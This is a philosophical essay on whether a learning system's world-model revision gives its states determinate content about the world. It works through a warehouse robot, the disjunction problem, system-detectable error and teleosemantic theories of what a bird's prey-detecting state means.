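# Whether revising a world-model gives a learning system determinate content about the world

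## The question, the terms and the argument to be tested

Philosophers and cognitive scientists often explain what a person, an animal or a machine does by supposing that some of its inner states are about things. A belief can be about the weather, and a memory can be about a house. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, calls such states representations, meaning parts of a cognitive system that stand for other things, often things outside it. It is hard to explain how a physical state can be about anything, since the firing of neurons is an event in the world and most events are not about anything. One kind of answer appeals to learning. Many systems, living and artificial, keep an internal model of their surroundings and change it when observations contradict it. The question is whether being corrected in this way is enough to make a state about the world, and if so, whether the state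 is about one definite thing.

Suppose a warehouse robot has driven the same aisles for a month and built a map of them. The map shows a charging post 4.0 m ahead. The robot's range sensor, pointed down the aisle, reads 4.6 m, and the robot revises the map. The next time it needs power, it plans its route using the new distance and docks.

An engineer could explain everything the robot does without saying, as we naturally would, that it had the post in the wrong place and found out. In the engineer's explanation, a stored number went into a subtraction, the result was not zero, and a rule changed the number. The question is whether the map entry is about that post or only works as if it were.

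If a technician had typed in the entry and labelled it "charging post 7", the label would get its meaning from the technician, much as a red octagon at a junction means "stop" because people have agreed that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this kind of meaning derived, and contrasts it with the meaning of thoughts, which seem to need no such agreement. Nobody labelled the robot's entry, so if it is about the post, facts about the robot and the warehouse have to make it so.

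Not everyone accepts that "about" and "as if about" differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*, Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs successfully predicts its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having them. Martínez asks for more, an account of what a state represents for the system that hosts it and not only for the scientists who study it.

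### The terms, on the robot

The *vehicle* is the physical state that carries content, here a pattern of charge in the robot's memory. The *content* is what that state represents, presumably that a charging post stands 4.0 m ahead, and it determines when the entry is right or wrong. Vehicle and content can vary independently. A pencil mark on a floor plan could have the same content, and the same pattern of charge in a different machine could represent a bank balance. Martínez notes that researchers usually distinguish vehicles by their effects on later processing, which lets them discuss a vehicle before anyone has decided what, if anything, it represents.

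The *world-model* is the internal structure from which the robot derives expectations about its surroundings: the map, an estimate of the robot's own position, and the rules that turn the two into a predicted sensor reading. An "expectation" is a figure computed in advance, nothing grander. *Prediction error* is the difference between the input the robot expected and the input it received, here 4.6 − 4.0 = 0.6 m. *Revision* is a lasting change to the world-model that a prediction error, or some other conflict the system detects, brings about. A simple robot might move the stored distance part of the way towards the reading:

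new distance = old distance + k × (reading − old distance)

where k is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how far the robot trusts its sensor. With k at 0.5 the entry goes from 4.0 to 4.3 m, and a second reading of 4.6 takes it to 4.45. A robot that registered the mismatch, swerved, and kept its old map would have had a prediction error and revised nothing.

A state *misrepresents* when its content does not fit how things are. If the entry is about the post, and the post stands 4.6 m away, the entry misrepresents it. Misrepresentation is a mismatch between the map and the aisle, whereas prediction error is a difference between two numbers inside the robot, though the two occur together in the example. Dust on the sensor could produce a prediction error of 0.6 m even when the map is right. And if somebody moves the post overnight, the map is wrong immediately, but there is no prediction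 error until the robot next looks. Philosophers often treat a capacity to misrepresent as essential to having content, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes, so a theory that leaves no room for mistakes faces an immediate objection.

*Indication* is a reliable correlation between an inner state and a condition in the world, and it is weaker than content. On Martínez's probabilistic definition, A indicates B if B is more likely given A than it is otherwise, that is, if P(B|A) > P(B). The robot's entry meets this condition, since a post is more likely to stand about 4 m ahead given that the map has one there. But so do many relations that are not representation. The inequality is equivalent to P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B), which is symmetric, so if the entry indicates the post, the post also indicates the entry. Representation is not symmetric,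 since the post does not represent the map. The entry also indicates many other things, such as the power cable that feeds the post and the echoes that reached the sensor last week. In its strictest form, indication also cannot be false. If smoke means fire in the sense in which an effect means its cause, then where there is smoke there was a fire, whereas a person can think that Colleen has measles when she does not.

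### The horse and the cow at night

The simplest theory of how a state gets its content is that the state is about whatever reliably causes it. Suppose a woman has an inner state, H, that horses set off. According to the theory, H means "horse". One night she walks past a field and a cow sets off H. We would normally say she has mistaken a cow for a horse, but the theory implies that she has made no mistake. Cows at night are among the causes of H, so H means "horse or cow at night", which is true of the cow she saw. The same reasoning rules out every other mistake, because whatever wrongly sets off a state becomes one of the things the state is about.

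This is called the *disjunction problem*, after the "or". Its best-known form goes back to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Boghossian states the problem in general terms in *Naturalizing Content*: applying a symbol falsely means applying it to something it doesn't cover, but under the simple theory a symbol covers everything that can cause it.

One might reply that cows set off H only occasionally, so the connection is not reliable. Cummins answers in *Covariance II* that the connection becomes reliable once the darkness, the distance and the cow are described in enough detail, and that some mistakes are systematic, as when a person takes every shrew for a mouse. Another reply limits the theory to good conditions, such as daylight and a short distance, in which only horses set off H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relays Fodor's objection that H might then mean "horse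 in daylight at a short distance". Fodor also objects that even if H does mean "horse" in daylight, this reply does not explain why it should still mean "horse" after dark, when the mistake happens.

The disjunction problem can also arise without error. In Boghossian's example, a thought about platypuses causes a thought about cows without anyone making a mistake, yet "cow" does not mean "cow or platypus-thought". Similarly, light from a dog forms an image on the retina, and that image causes the thought of a dog at least as directly as the dog does, yet the thought is about the dog. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992) conclude in *Robustness without asymmetry* that "the disjunction problem" is a name for several related problems, which may well need different solutions.

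The same cluster of problems arises for the robot. A steel shelf upright of the right width might give the same echo as a post, so the map entry could mean "post" or "post or upright". The post affects the map only through the sensor, so the entry could also be about the sensor readings rather than the post. In the usual vocabulary, the post is *distal*, meaning out in the world, and the stimulation through which it affects the robot is *proximal*. Content is *determinate* if it is one of these candidates rather than any of the others that fit the same facts.

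### Whether it has content, what content, and whether the content is true

Successful behaviour does not settle whether the entry has any content. A robot with no map, built to drive towards a lamp on the post, would also reach its charger. Martínez gives the human parallel of catching a ball. A fielder might compute where the ball will land and go there, or might simply run so that the ball appears to move at a constant velocity. On the second account, inner representations play no role.

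Whether something has content is a separate question from what its content is. Place cells, for example, are neurons whose activity varies with an animal's location. Many researchers believe that this activity at least sometimes represents places rather than, say, days of the week, and a theory of content should explain why. Some theorists want to answer both questions together, but many take them one at a time.

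Whether the content is true depends on what the content is and on what the world is like. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the truth of a belief that today is sunny depends on the weather and on the belief being about sunshine rather than heat. The post is 4.6 m away, so an entry that means "charging post 4.0 m ahead" is false, while an entry that means "something solid within ten metres" is true and was true before the robot touched the post.

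The word "wrong" makes it easy to confuse these questions. Saying that the robot found its map wrong is a claim about truth, and it assumes both that the map had content and which content it had. The argument that revision suffices must instead establish these things, starting from the fact of correction.

### The six-step argument

1. A state has content if the system can find it wrong.
2. A learner that revises its world-model when observations conflict with it finds its states wrong.
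3. What would make a state right is fixed by the learning that revises it.
4. What is so fixed lies outside the system.
5. It is one thing rather than several that fit the same revisions.
6. Where the state concerns a particular object, it is that object and no duplicate.

This argument is a reconstruction, not any one author's text. Steps 1 and 2 validly imply that a revising learner's states have content, so anyone who denies that conclusion has to deny one of the two steps. They don't establish what the content is, so the argument needs a new premise, step 3, which holds that the way the robot corrects its entry determines what state of affairs would make the entry right. Step 4 locates that state of affairs in the aisle rather than in the sensor. Step 5 narrows it to a single candidate, "post" rather than "post or upright".

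Step 6 matters only for states that concern one particular object. If a second post of the same make stands in the next aisle, the entry is still supposed to be about the first post, even though the sensor would give the same reading in front of either. Philosophers call this *singular reference*, which means being about one particular object rather than whatever fits a description.

A reader might accept only part of the argument. Someone might accept everything up to step 4 and hold that the map is about the aisle, but that there is no fact of the matter about which of several things in the aisle the entry picks out. Someone else might accept that the entry represents something as a post, but not that it refers to *this* post. Even accepting the whole argument does not establish that the map is accurate, since a robot with a very inaccurate map could satisfy all six steps so long as it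 corrected the map in the right way.

The theory in Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2021) is close to steps 1 to 5. In brief, a state's content is whatever property error-correcting learning would lead the state to indicate better, if learning changes the state at all. Buckner has in mind systems that compute their own errors. He argues that when a programmer supplies the right answers, the programmer is doing what the theory is supposed to explain. The system must also do more than detect an error; it must be disposed to change the state so that the error becomes less likely. Step 6 goes beyond his theory, because the contents he assigns are properties, such as being a cat, and not individual cats.

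### Sufficient and necessary

The six steps form an argument that revising a world-model in the way described is sufficient for a system to have determinate content about the world. The argument leaves open whether revising is also necessary for such content. Sufficiency is a reasonable goal on its own. Boghossian quotes Fodor as asking a theory of meaning for sufficient conditions for one bit of the world to be about another, stated without using the notion of meaning.

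The claim that revision is sufficient for determinate content and the claim that it is necessary have to be tested against different evidence. Suppose a frog snaps at pellets all its life and never learns to tell them from flies. Whatever its states are about, the frog is not a counterexample to sufficiency, because it does not revise. If its states do represent flies, then revision is not necessary, but this does not affect the six-step argument. Buckner leaves room for simpler kinds of content, which might come from natural selection or basic associative learning and need no prediction-error correction. A system that revises but has no content, or only indeterminate content, would refute sufficiency. So would a pair of systems that revise alike in matching surroundings but differ in what their states are about.

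An intermediate position holds that revision contributes to determinate content but is not enough without something else, perhaps a history of selection, a commitment to norms, or consciousness. A counterexample to revision alone does not refute this view. But showing that the combination yields determinate content would not show that revision contributes to it. To show that, one would have to remove revision, keep the other factors, and see whether the system still has determinate content.

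## Errors that a system can detect for itself

*System-detectable error* is error that the system itself, and not only an observer, can register and act on. An observer may know of an error first, as when a warehouse manager hears that somebody has moved a robot's charging post and the robot has not yet registered that its map is wrong.

The term comes from Mark Bickhard, whose theory of mind gives it a central place. *The interactivist model* (Bickhard 2009) requires any theory of representation to explain how a creature can detect its own errors, "however fallibly and occasionally". Otherwise, he argues, the theory leaves no room for learning or error-guided behaviour. In *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, he adds that a theory should avoid making content depend on an outside observer. If only an observer can tell that a state is wrong, then the standard of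 right and wrong is the observer's, and so is the content.

Correlation alone doesn't supply a standard for error. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares what several sciences mean by "representation", describes a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, so that she reaches left for things on her right. Her inner states still depend on the visual stimulus as much as anyone else's, so measuring that dependence gives no grounds for saying that anything is wrong with her visual system. But she herself has grounds to think something is wrong when she reaches for an object and misses it.

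Steps 1 and 2 of the six-step argument both depend on what it means for a system to "find" a state wrong.

### Where borrowed content runs out

Bickhard argues mainly against the view that all representation is *encoding*, in which one thing stands in for another. In Morse code, three dots stand in for the letter S. The dots are useful because a telegraph wire can carry them, but they mean S only because people who already knew the letter agreed on the substitution.

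An encoding gets its content from the representation it stands in for, which may in turn get its content from another. In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, Bickhard argues that this chain must end at some lowest level, because otherwise nothing in it would have content. Take a symbol X on that level. By assumption, X does not stand in for any other representation. If X is still an encoding, it can only stand in for itself, and "X represents whatever X represents" gives X no content. So if the symbols on the lowest level are encodings, they have no content, and neither does anything that gets its content from them. Since some states plainly do have content, Bickhard concludes that representation must have some other basis.

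Bickhard rejects the reply that the lowest level gets its content directly from the world by correlating with it. His example is a neutrino detector in a mine. The detector's count varies with fusion in the sun, and physicists can learn about the sun from it because they already know about neutrinos, fusion and the connection between them. The detector has none of this knowledge. Similarly, nothing in the activity of the optic nerve specifies which of the many things it correlates with is its content.

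The regress argument is weaker against this reply than it looks. It shows that the lowest level can't borrow its content, but a causal theorist never said that it did. She thinks the correlation gives a state its content whether or not anybody knows about it. Bickhard's real objection to her rests on a separate premise, that a system must have access to the content of its own states. He supports this premise by pointing out that a creature can't learn from an error that makes no difference inside it. That is a good reason to think that learners have access to *something* when they go wrong, but it is harder to show that they have access to a content.

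### Failed interactions

Bickhard's own theory, *interactivism*, starts from a system that deals with its surroundings and ends up in one of two internal states, A or B. Some surroundings leave it in A and others in B. The two states sort the surroundings, but Bickhard denies that they represent anything so far. Now give the system a goal, and let it try one routine when it is in A and another when it is in B. Being in A now amounts to a prediction that these are surroundings in which the first routine will work. If the routine fails, the prediction was false. The failure is also an event inside the system, so it can set off something else, such as a search for a better routine. (Bickhard says that A "indicates" the routine. He means that A makes the switch to it possible, and not that the two correlate.)

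The standard of success comes from self-maintenance. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in oxygen, but it has no alternatives to choose from. A bacterium can select whichever activity helps keep it alive, swimming when it is heading up a sugar gradient and tumbling when it is heading down. Engaging in an activity presupposes that the surroundings are of a kind in which it will help, and for Bickhard this presupposition is the simplest kind of content. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) restates the view, describing content as a self-maintaining system's anticipation of possible interactions. Bickhard doesn't limit content to organisms, however. In the essay on machines he requires only a system with goals, which he thinks is in principle easy to build.

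Content of this kind concerns what the system can do. Following the psychologist Jean Piaget, Bickhard describes a child's representation of a toy block as a web of possible interactions. The child can look at the front of the block, then turn it over and see the back. These possibilities remain after the block spends a night in the toy box, but not if it burns. The robot's map entry would similarly mean something like "driving 4.0 m from here and plugging in will start the current". If the robot drives 4.0 m, plugs in and no current flows, a circuit in the robot can register that its anticipation has failed.

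Bickhard's proposal is an ingenious answer to the old sceptical argument that nobody can check their own representations, because they would have to step outside them to compare them with the world. His creature compares what happens in it with what it was prepared for, and the world helps to determine what happens. But the creature can infer little about the cause of a failure from the failure alone. Docking fails if the post has moved, but also if the plug is bent or the power is off. Bickhard accepts that a system is fallible when it tries to discover the reasons for an error.

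### The frog and Macbeth

A frog will snap at a small pellet as readily as at a fly. Shakespeare's Macbeth sees a dagger in the air, reaches for it and grasps nothing. Both are mistaken, but the frog has no way of telling flies from pellets, whereas Fodor says that he and Macbeth "are both in a position to recover" (quoted in Bielecka and Miłkowski, *Representationalism and Rationality*). Bielecka and Miłkowski take Fodor to mean that the ability to detect an error is evidence that the content belongs to the creature's own psychology. Macbeth can register evidence that there is no dagger, so it is reasonable to say that he, and not only his audience, took there to be one.

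On Bickhard's account, the frog can still detect some errors. If its tongue comes back empty, the interaction has failed, much as docking fails. But the frog cannot register the difference between a pellet and a fly. If detectable error is the guide to content, the frog can be wrong about whether there is something to swallow, but not about whether that thing is a fly. An observer who says the frog mistook a pellet for a fly is relying on a distinction the frog never draws. Theories that base content on what the snapping evolved to do can imply otherwise.

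### Conflict among a system's own states

*Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, a chapter by Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski, explains error detection as coherence checking, in which a system searches for conflict among its own states. Macbeth, for example, sees a dagger but cannot grasp it. The check is purely computational, so a mechanism can carry it out without first having the function of representing anything. This matters if error detection is to help explain representation and not presuppose it. Bielecka's *What is Misrepresentation?* (2025) devotes one chapter to Bickhard's model and system-detectable error, and the next to a coherence-based account.

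On this account, a system can detect an error without waiting for an action to fail. Bielecka and Miłkowski describe a student, Alice, who remembers that her bus comes at 9:05 and sits down to wait, unaware that the company cancelled the service the day before. We explain her failure by a false belief, because otherwise we would have to call her irrational. She might discover the mistake by waiting in vain, as in Bickhard's theory, but a text message from a friend would also reveal it, because it would conflict with what she remembers.

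Bielecka and Miłkowski hold that a discrepancy bears on content only if it affects a further mechanism that is sensitive to whether a state is accurate, and not only to the state's physical properties. Their example is a controller that compares two or more independent speed indicators. By contrast, they hold that the Watt governor, which controls a steam engine with spinning weights that close the valve as the engine speeds up, measures and controls without representing anything. They apply the same test to machine learning. Training computes a difference between expected and actual values, but they argue that this alone does not make the data structure a representation. Many trained networks detect no discrepancies in use, because they no longer change. Bielecka and Miłkowski allow that a network that keeps updating could track its own accuracy, citing Buckner, who also requires that the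 error lead to revision.

*What does it mean to represent?* (2022) sketches a circuit that could help a system detect its own errors. The circuit has units that stand for concepts and error units that become active when part of a pattern is missing. If a cook is curing meat and has no salt, an error unit for salt could become active and prompt him to fetch some. The paper recommends that neuroscientists test whether a signal can trigger errors like this before they call it a representation.

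### What a state is checked against

A chess program looks several moves ahead and needs to describe the position that would result. By mistake it describes a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects the move it was considering. *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (Cummins 1996) uses this case to distinguish a representation's *content* from its *target*. The content is the position that the description fits, and the target is the position that the program was supposed to describe at that point. An error is a mismatch between the two. The same description would have been correct if the program had needed to describe that stalemate.

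The target depends on the mechanism that produces the representation. A program might have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION, and the rest of the program treats whatever value it holds as the current position. Cummins calls a mechanism with this kind of job an "intender". He also distinguishes error from falsehood. Suppose an examination asks for the best description of an effect in letter recognition, and a student answers that people recognise letters more easily in words than on their own. The answer is true, but it is still an error because people also recognise letters more easily in pronounceable non-words, and the correct answer covered both.

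In these terms, the robot's "4.0" is wrong only as a value for the distance to this post, and it might be exactly right for a post in another aisle. So a system can find a state wrong only if something already determines what the state was supposed to represent. Cummins holds that the system's functional design determines this. Bickhard objects that this leaves the standard of correctness unexplained, and uses Cummins's example of a toy car that steers by following a groove in a card. A groove with the shape of the maze takes the car through. But if the aim were to hit a particular wall, the same card would be a bad guide, and the match between card and maze doesn't determine which aim is right.

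### Does a conflict show that anything is false?

Critics object that checking one inner state against another detects incoherence rather than falsehood. Two states can agree when both are false, and they can conflict when one is true, as when a reading from a dusty sensor contradicts an accurate map. Bickhard raises a version of this objection against his opponents, arguing that if encodings are a creature's only access to the world, it can check them only against other encodings. The same objection could be raised against Bickhard, since the rest of a robot detects a failed docking only through another internal state.

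Defenders of coherence can reply that detection need not be infallible. If two states can't both be true, a conflict between them shows that at least one is false. If two speed indicators work independently, their agreement is some evidence that both are right. Gładziejewski (2020), in *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?*, a commentary on an earlier book by Bielecka, argues that coherence is, other things being equal, a guide to truth. He considers cases from research on perception, motor control, memory and cognitive dissonance in which making states cohere seems to systematically produce false ones, and argues that they are not real counterexamples.

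I think this reply succeeds against someone who doubts that coherence is reliable, but it doesn't help step 1.

Two states can contradict each other only if each is true or false. The figures 4.0 and 4.6 conflict if both give the distance to the same post, but as bare numbers they are just different. The check for such conflicts is pure computation, so it can't give the states their truth conditions.

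In *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, Bielecka and Miłkowski hold that representational mechanisms have the biological function of representing, and that error detection makes the truth or falsity of a state causally relevant to what the system does. They also treat error detection as evidence of which content a state has. On their view, then, error detection shows that content affects what a system does, but the content comes partly from the system's functions.

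Bickhard needs a stronger claim, because he wants a failed interaction to show that some content was false. A sceptic could say that a routine can fail, as a key can fail to turn, without any content being false. Bickhard answers that the routine presupposed something about its surroundings. But by his own account, the work of one organ also presupposes the work of others, and nobody infers that an artery represents the heart. For representation, he adds an anticipation whose failure the system can detect. Detection therefore has to turn the presupposition into content, and the sceptic will ask how it does so.

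### Being wrong without being able to find out

In *More about Error*, the next chapter of his book, Cummins calls an error *forced* when a system cannot avoid it because its scheme of representation contains nothing that would be correct. The Fahrenheit scale, for example, cannot represent one temperature as twice another. Similarly, a person who has never heard of shrews may have to class one as a mouse. A zoologist who mistakes a vole for a mouse makes an unforced error, because she already has the right category.

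Suppose the robot's map can represent only fixed posts, but the charging post stands on a trolley that staff move around. Every morning the robot's prediction is wrong, and it revises the map by adding another fixed position. It can detect the mismatch each time and still never represent the post as movable, so a forced error can be detectable. But a person who knows nothing of shrews and calls a shrew a "mouse" may never come across anything that conflicts with that label, and it would be odd to say that she was therefore not mistaken.

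Success can also hide an error. Cummins points out that a field mouse may do better with a quick system that often mistakes crows for hawks than with a slower, more accurate one, because crows are common and missing a hawk is fatal. When the mouse bolts from a crow, it escapes, so it has no failed action from which to learn that the bird was harmless.

These cases show that a creature can be wrong without being able to find out, so detectability is not necessary for error. This is consistent with step 1, which says only that detectability is sufficient. The cases do count against the view, which Bielecka and Miłkowski attribute to the philosopher Donald Davidson, that a creature errs only if it can recognise the error. They count less clearly against Bickhard, who requires only that a creature be able to detect some of its errors. A mouse that sometimes recognises a crow in time meets that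 requirement.

### The thermostat and the noise filter

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools and switches on the furnace. It responds to a discrepancy but revises nothing, so Step 2 doesn't apply to it. Bickhard mentions the thermostat as a trivial case of a goal-directed switch and concedes that failure has very little effect in such minimal systems. Failure has more effect if it triggers a process that tries new ways of operating until one works, which is a simple form of learning.

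An adaptive noise filter does learn. Suppose a pilot's microphone picks up her voice and the engine, while a second microphone picks up only the engine. The filter multiplies the second signal by a stored weight to predict the engine noise in the first, subtracts the prediction, and sends on what is left. It also uses what is left to adjust the weight:

new weight = old weight + 0.01 × leftover × engine signal

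Suppose the weight is 0.5, the engine signal is 10 and the pilot's microphone reads 8. The filter predicts 5 units of engine noise, which leaves 3 unexplained, so it raises the weight to 0.8. If the pilot was silent, all 8 units were engine noise and the new weight is correct. If 3 of the units were her voice, the old weight was correct and the adjustment made it wrong. The filter makes the same adjustment in both cases, because nothing in it distinguishes an error in the weight from the pilot's voice. Such filters still work because the voice tends to average out over many samples.

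The six-step argument needs "finding a state wrong" to mean the same thing in steps 1 and 2. If it means only having a prediction error and making a lasting revision, step 2 is true of every revising learner, including the filter, but step 1 then implies that the filter's weight has content. If it means detecting that the state, rather than something else, is at fault, step 1 is much more plausible, but step 2 is false of the filter. Step 2 is also false of the robot's simple updating rule, which moves the map entry halfway towards the reading whether the post has moved or the sensor is dusty.

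A defender could accept that the filter has very modest content. Bickhard would have some sympathy with this. He thinks it is a virtue of a theory to allow trivial cases, because a property that existed only in complicated systems would be unlikely to have evolved. But "content" would then cover many circuits whose behaviour engineers explain well without it.

The other option is to restrict the argument to learners that can check where a fault lies. One could add a detector that stops the filter adjusting while the pilot speaks, or let the robot compare its range sensor with a count of its wheel turns before it changes the map. These systems come closer to detecting that one of their own states is wrong. But the sensor and the wheel counter contradict each other only if both are measuring the distance to the post. Bielecka and Miłkowski would appeal to the mechanisms' functions to establish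 that they are, and Bickhard would appeal to the system's goals and how it maintains itself, so revision alone doesn't establish it on either account.

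## Content fixed by what past learning selected

Engineers gave the warehouse robot's instruments the job of measuring distance, but nobody designed a bird's brain. On one reading of step 3 of the six-step argument, learning gives states their jobs. If a bird learned to peck whenever a certain state was active, and learned this because the state correlated with food, then the state's job may be to signal food.

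*Teleosemantic* theories explain a state's content through functions. The functions may belong to the state itself or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, to the systems that use it.

### What a heart is for

A heart reliably pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, explains the difference by selection. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped those ancestors survive and have offspring with similar hearts. The noise contributed nothing to this.

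Something can have a function of this kind without performing it. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the first theories of this type, stresses that she defines a thing's function by its history and not merely by its present properties or dispositions.

For systems that nobody designed, Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, counts only natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to an organism's survival as sources of function. He limits the sources because Larry Wright's well-known formula, on which a thing has the function of doing F if it is there because it does F, is too broad. A small rock on a river bed may stay in place because it holds up a larger rock, and a leaking gas hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons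 everyone who comes to repair it. Both fit the formula, but neither has a function in the sense that a theory of content needs.

Explaining content by function rather than correlation makes error possible. In Ryder's example, a thermometer has a small hole in the glass and reads 10 °C when the air is at 12 °C. The height of the column correlates with a long list of combinations of temperatures and holes. But the column's function is to carry information about temperature, so the reading is wrong.

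### Recruiting an indicator

Fred Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) applies this idea to learning. Stich's *Building Belief* (1990) illustrates the theory with a rat in a box. When a light is on, pressing a bar delivers food. The rat already has an inner state, N, that is active when the light is on, but at first N does not affect whether the rat presses the bar. The food reinforces pressing when the light is on, so conditioning connects N to pressing.

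In Dretske's view, the internal state N came to control pressing *because* it indicated that the light was on. N thereby acquired the function of indicating this, and to have that function is to represent the light as on. If N later becomes active when the light is off, it still has that function, so it misrepresents the light as on.

On this theory, content also helps explain behaviour. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske compares two causes of a cursor's movement on a screen. Moving the mouse triggers the movement, while the hardware and programming explain why moving the mouse has that effect. Similarly, activity in the rat's brain triggers each press, and the fact that N indicated the light explains why the brain is now wired so that N leads to pressing.

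### How reliable the indicator has to be

Buckner argues that Dretske faces a dilemma over what "indicates" means. In Dretske's earlier work, N indicates F only if N never occurs without F, so that P(F|N) = 1. Suppose a bird learns to peck in an aviary where houseflies are the only small moving things, and the state N that controls its pecking is active only when a housefly is there, so P(housefly|N) = 1. If the bird later moves to a garden and a flake of ash activates N, the bird has made a mistake, because N acquired its function in the aviary.

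However, the bird could not have made a mistake while it was learning. A single false alarm in the aviary would have brought the probability below 1, so N would not have indicated houseflies at all. Buckner objects that real learners make mistakes throughout training and settle for imperfect signals when better ones would take too much effort. Human experts also go on improving for decades, so there is no natural point at which learning ends and error becomes possible. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, likewise argues that Dretske's appeal to learning does not make misrepresentation possible.

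Perfect correlation alone doesn't make content determinate either. Every housefly in the aviary is also a fly, an item of prey and a small dark moving speck, so all four have a probability of 1. According to Ryder, Dretske's earlier theory added that the content must be among the most specific information the state carries. That requirement would favour "housefly".

Now suppose that the bird learned in the garden and that N was active 100 times during its training. Suppose also that a housefly was present 60 of those times, another kind of fly 25 times, some other edible flying insect 7 times, and a flake of drifting ash 6 times. The other 2 times, nothing was there, and noise in the bird's visual system activated N. All the insects and flakes looked to the bird like small dark moving specks.

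| Candidate content | Occasions out of 100 | Probability, given N |
|---|---|---|
| Housefly | 60 | 0.60 |
| Fly | 85 | 0.85 |
| Prey | 92 | 0.92 |
| Small dark moving speck | 98 | 0.98 |

If indication requires a probability of 1, N indicates only something like "speck or visual noise", which was true every time.

If a lower probability is enough, the bird can make mistakes, but too many candidates qualify. A threshold of 0.9 admits "prey" and "speck", and a threshold of 0.8 admits "fly" as well. Choosing the most probable candidate would favour "speck", but "speck or visual noise" is more probable still. As Shea points out, a disjunction is always at least as probable as either of its parts. Ryder adds that no single threshold could suit every state, because anger, for example, is harder to judge than temperature. Setting a separate threshold for each state would require knowing in advance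 what the state represents.

Dretske answers that function selects one candidate from the many that N indicates. Buckner replies that reinforcement is sensitive only to how well things correlate with reward, and all four candidates correlate with it to some degree. If the garden bird swallowed every insect it pecked at, it got 92 meals. "Prey" matches the meals exactly, while "speck" matches the activity of N most closely. Dretske needs one condition that N indicates and that also explains why relying on N led to reward, and his theory has no rule for weighing these requirements against each other.

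When the bird pecked at ash, it made a mistake if N means "prey" but not if N means "speck". Buckner quotes Dretske admitting that, without a determinate function, one can excuse any apparent error by changing what the state is supposed to indicate.

Stich shows that it can even be unclear what a state indicates. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but don't taste foul. A bird's avoidance state indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, and "monarch or viceroy" where viceroys are common. Stich imagines a region in which viceroys become gradually rarer from one end to the other. There is no principled point at which the state stops indicating "monarch or viceroy" and starts indicating monarchs, so there is no principled way to say whether a bird in the middle that avoids a rare viceroy has made a mistake.

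In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) also concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though he thinks parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

### What the bird's state means on three later theories

Millikan starts from the system that uses a signal. *Teleosemantics* explains her approach with the alarm calls of monkeys. The monkeys run up trees when they hear the leopard call and look up when they hear the eagle call. The monkey that calls is the *producer*, and the monkey that responds is the *consumer*. A call is true when the consumer's response would help it survive. Running up a tree helps when a leopard is nearby, so the leopard call represents that a leopard is nearby.

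The consumer here is whatever in the bird turns N into pecking and swallowing. Those responses fed the bird because there was something to eat, not because the thing was dark or belonged to a particular species. So on Millikan's theory N most plausibly means "prey", and the bird made 8 mistakes in the garden, 6 with ash and 2 with nothing there. Although the bird learned to rely on N, on her theory the function comes from evolution, because learned behaviours inherit functions from the learning mechanisms that produce them.

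Karen Neander starts from what activates the state. According to Shea, she ties content to the properties that an animal is causally sensitive to and can tell apart. The garden bird responds to small dark moving specks and can't distinguish insects from ash, so on her account N means "small dark moving speck". Pecking at ash was not a mistake, because the detector did what selection had shaped it to do. Only the 2 activations from visual noise were mistakes.

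Shea objects that such contents do little to explain failure. If the bird moves to a garden full of ash and goes hungry, the obvious explanation is that it keeps mistaking ash for food, but on Neander's theory it represents the specks correctly every time. A defender could answer that the bird goes hungry because few specks in that garden are edible. This explains the hunger, but by the lack of food in the garden rather than by an error in the bird's representation.

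Some thought experiments favour Neander, including one from Paul Pietroski that Shea discusses. Imaginary creatures called kimus are attracted to the red of the setting sun, so they climb hills at dusk and avoid predators called snorfs, which hunt only in the valleys. Kimus that climbed survived for that reason, but no living kimu has ever responded to a snorf. It seems odd to say that a kimu looking at the sun represents the absence of snorfs. Shea gives little weight to this intuition and suspects that people have it because they imagine the kimus consciously seeing red. If kimus were as simple as the systems he studies, he would say they represent the direction free of snorfs.

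On Shea's theory, content depends on the explanation of how a system came to do something reliably and how it does it. He looks for an outcome that the system produces in varied conditions and that selection, learning or survival has stabilised. He then asks which correlations between inner states and the world most directly explain how the system achieves that outcome. Those correlations determine the content, even if others are stronger.

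For the bird, the outcome is catching something edible. The bird was not fed by its prey's being small and dark, so "speck" is ruled out. A pattern of light on the bird's retina explains its success only because the pattern correlates with an insect, so Shea prefers the insect to the pattern. (Dretske argues separately for the same preference, on the basis that a creature can detect one thing by many sensory routes.) "Housefly" explains only 60 of the 92 meals. That leaves "fly" and "flying nutritious thing". Shea considers the same pair for a frog and concludes that nothing determines which of the two is the content.

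| Theory | Content of N | Mistakes in 100 activations |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | "Prey" | 8 |
| Neander | "Small dark moving speck" | 2 |
| Shea | "Fly" or "flying nutritious thing" | 15 or 8 |

Shea doesn't regard this indeterminacy as a defect. A simple mechanism for catching prey does nothing that depends on the difference between his two candidates, so he sees no reason to expect its content to distinguish between them. He expects more determinate content where a state has several uses or has proved useful in varied situations. On his reading, Millikan's theory also leaves content indeterminate between properties that explain success equally well. Neander avoids the choice between "fly" and "prey", but Shea says she needs another principle to make the content the speck in the world rather than the stimulation it causes.

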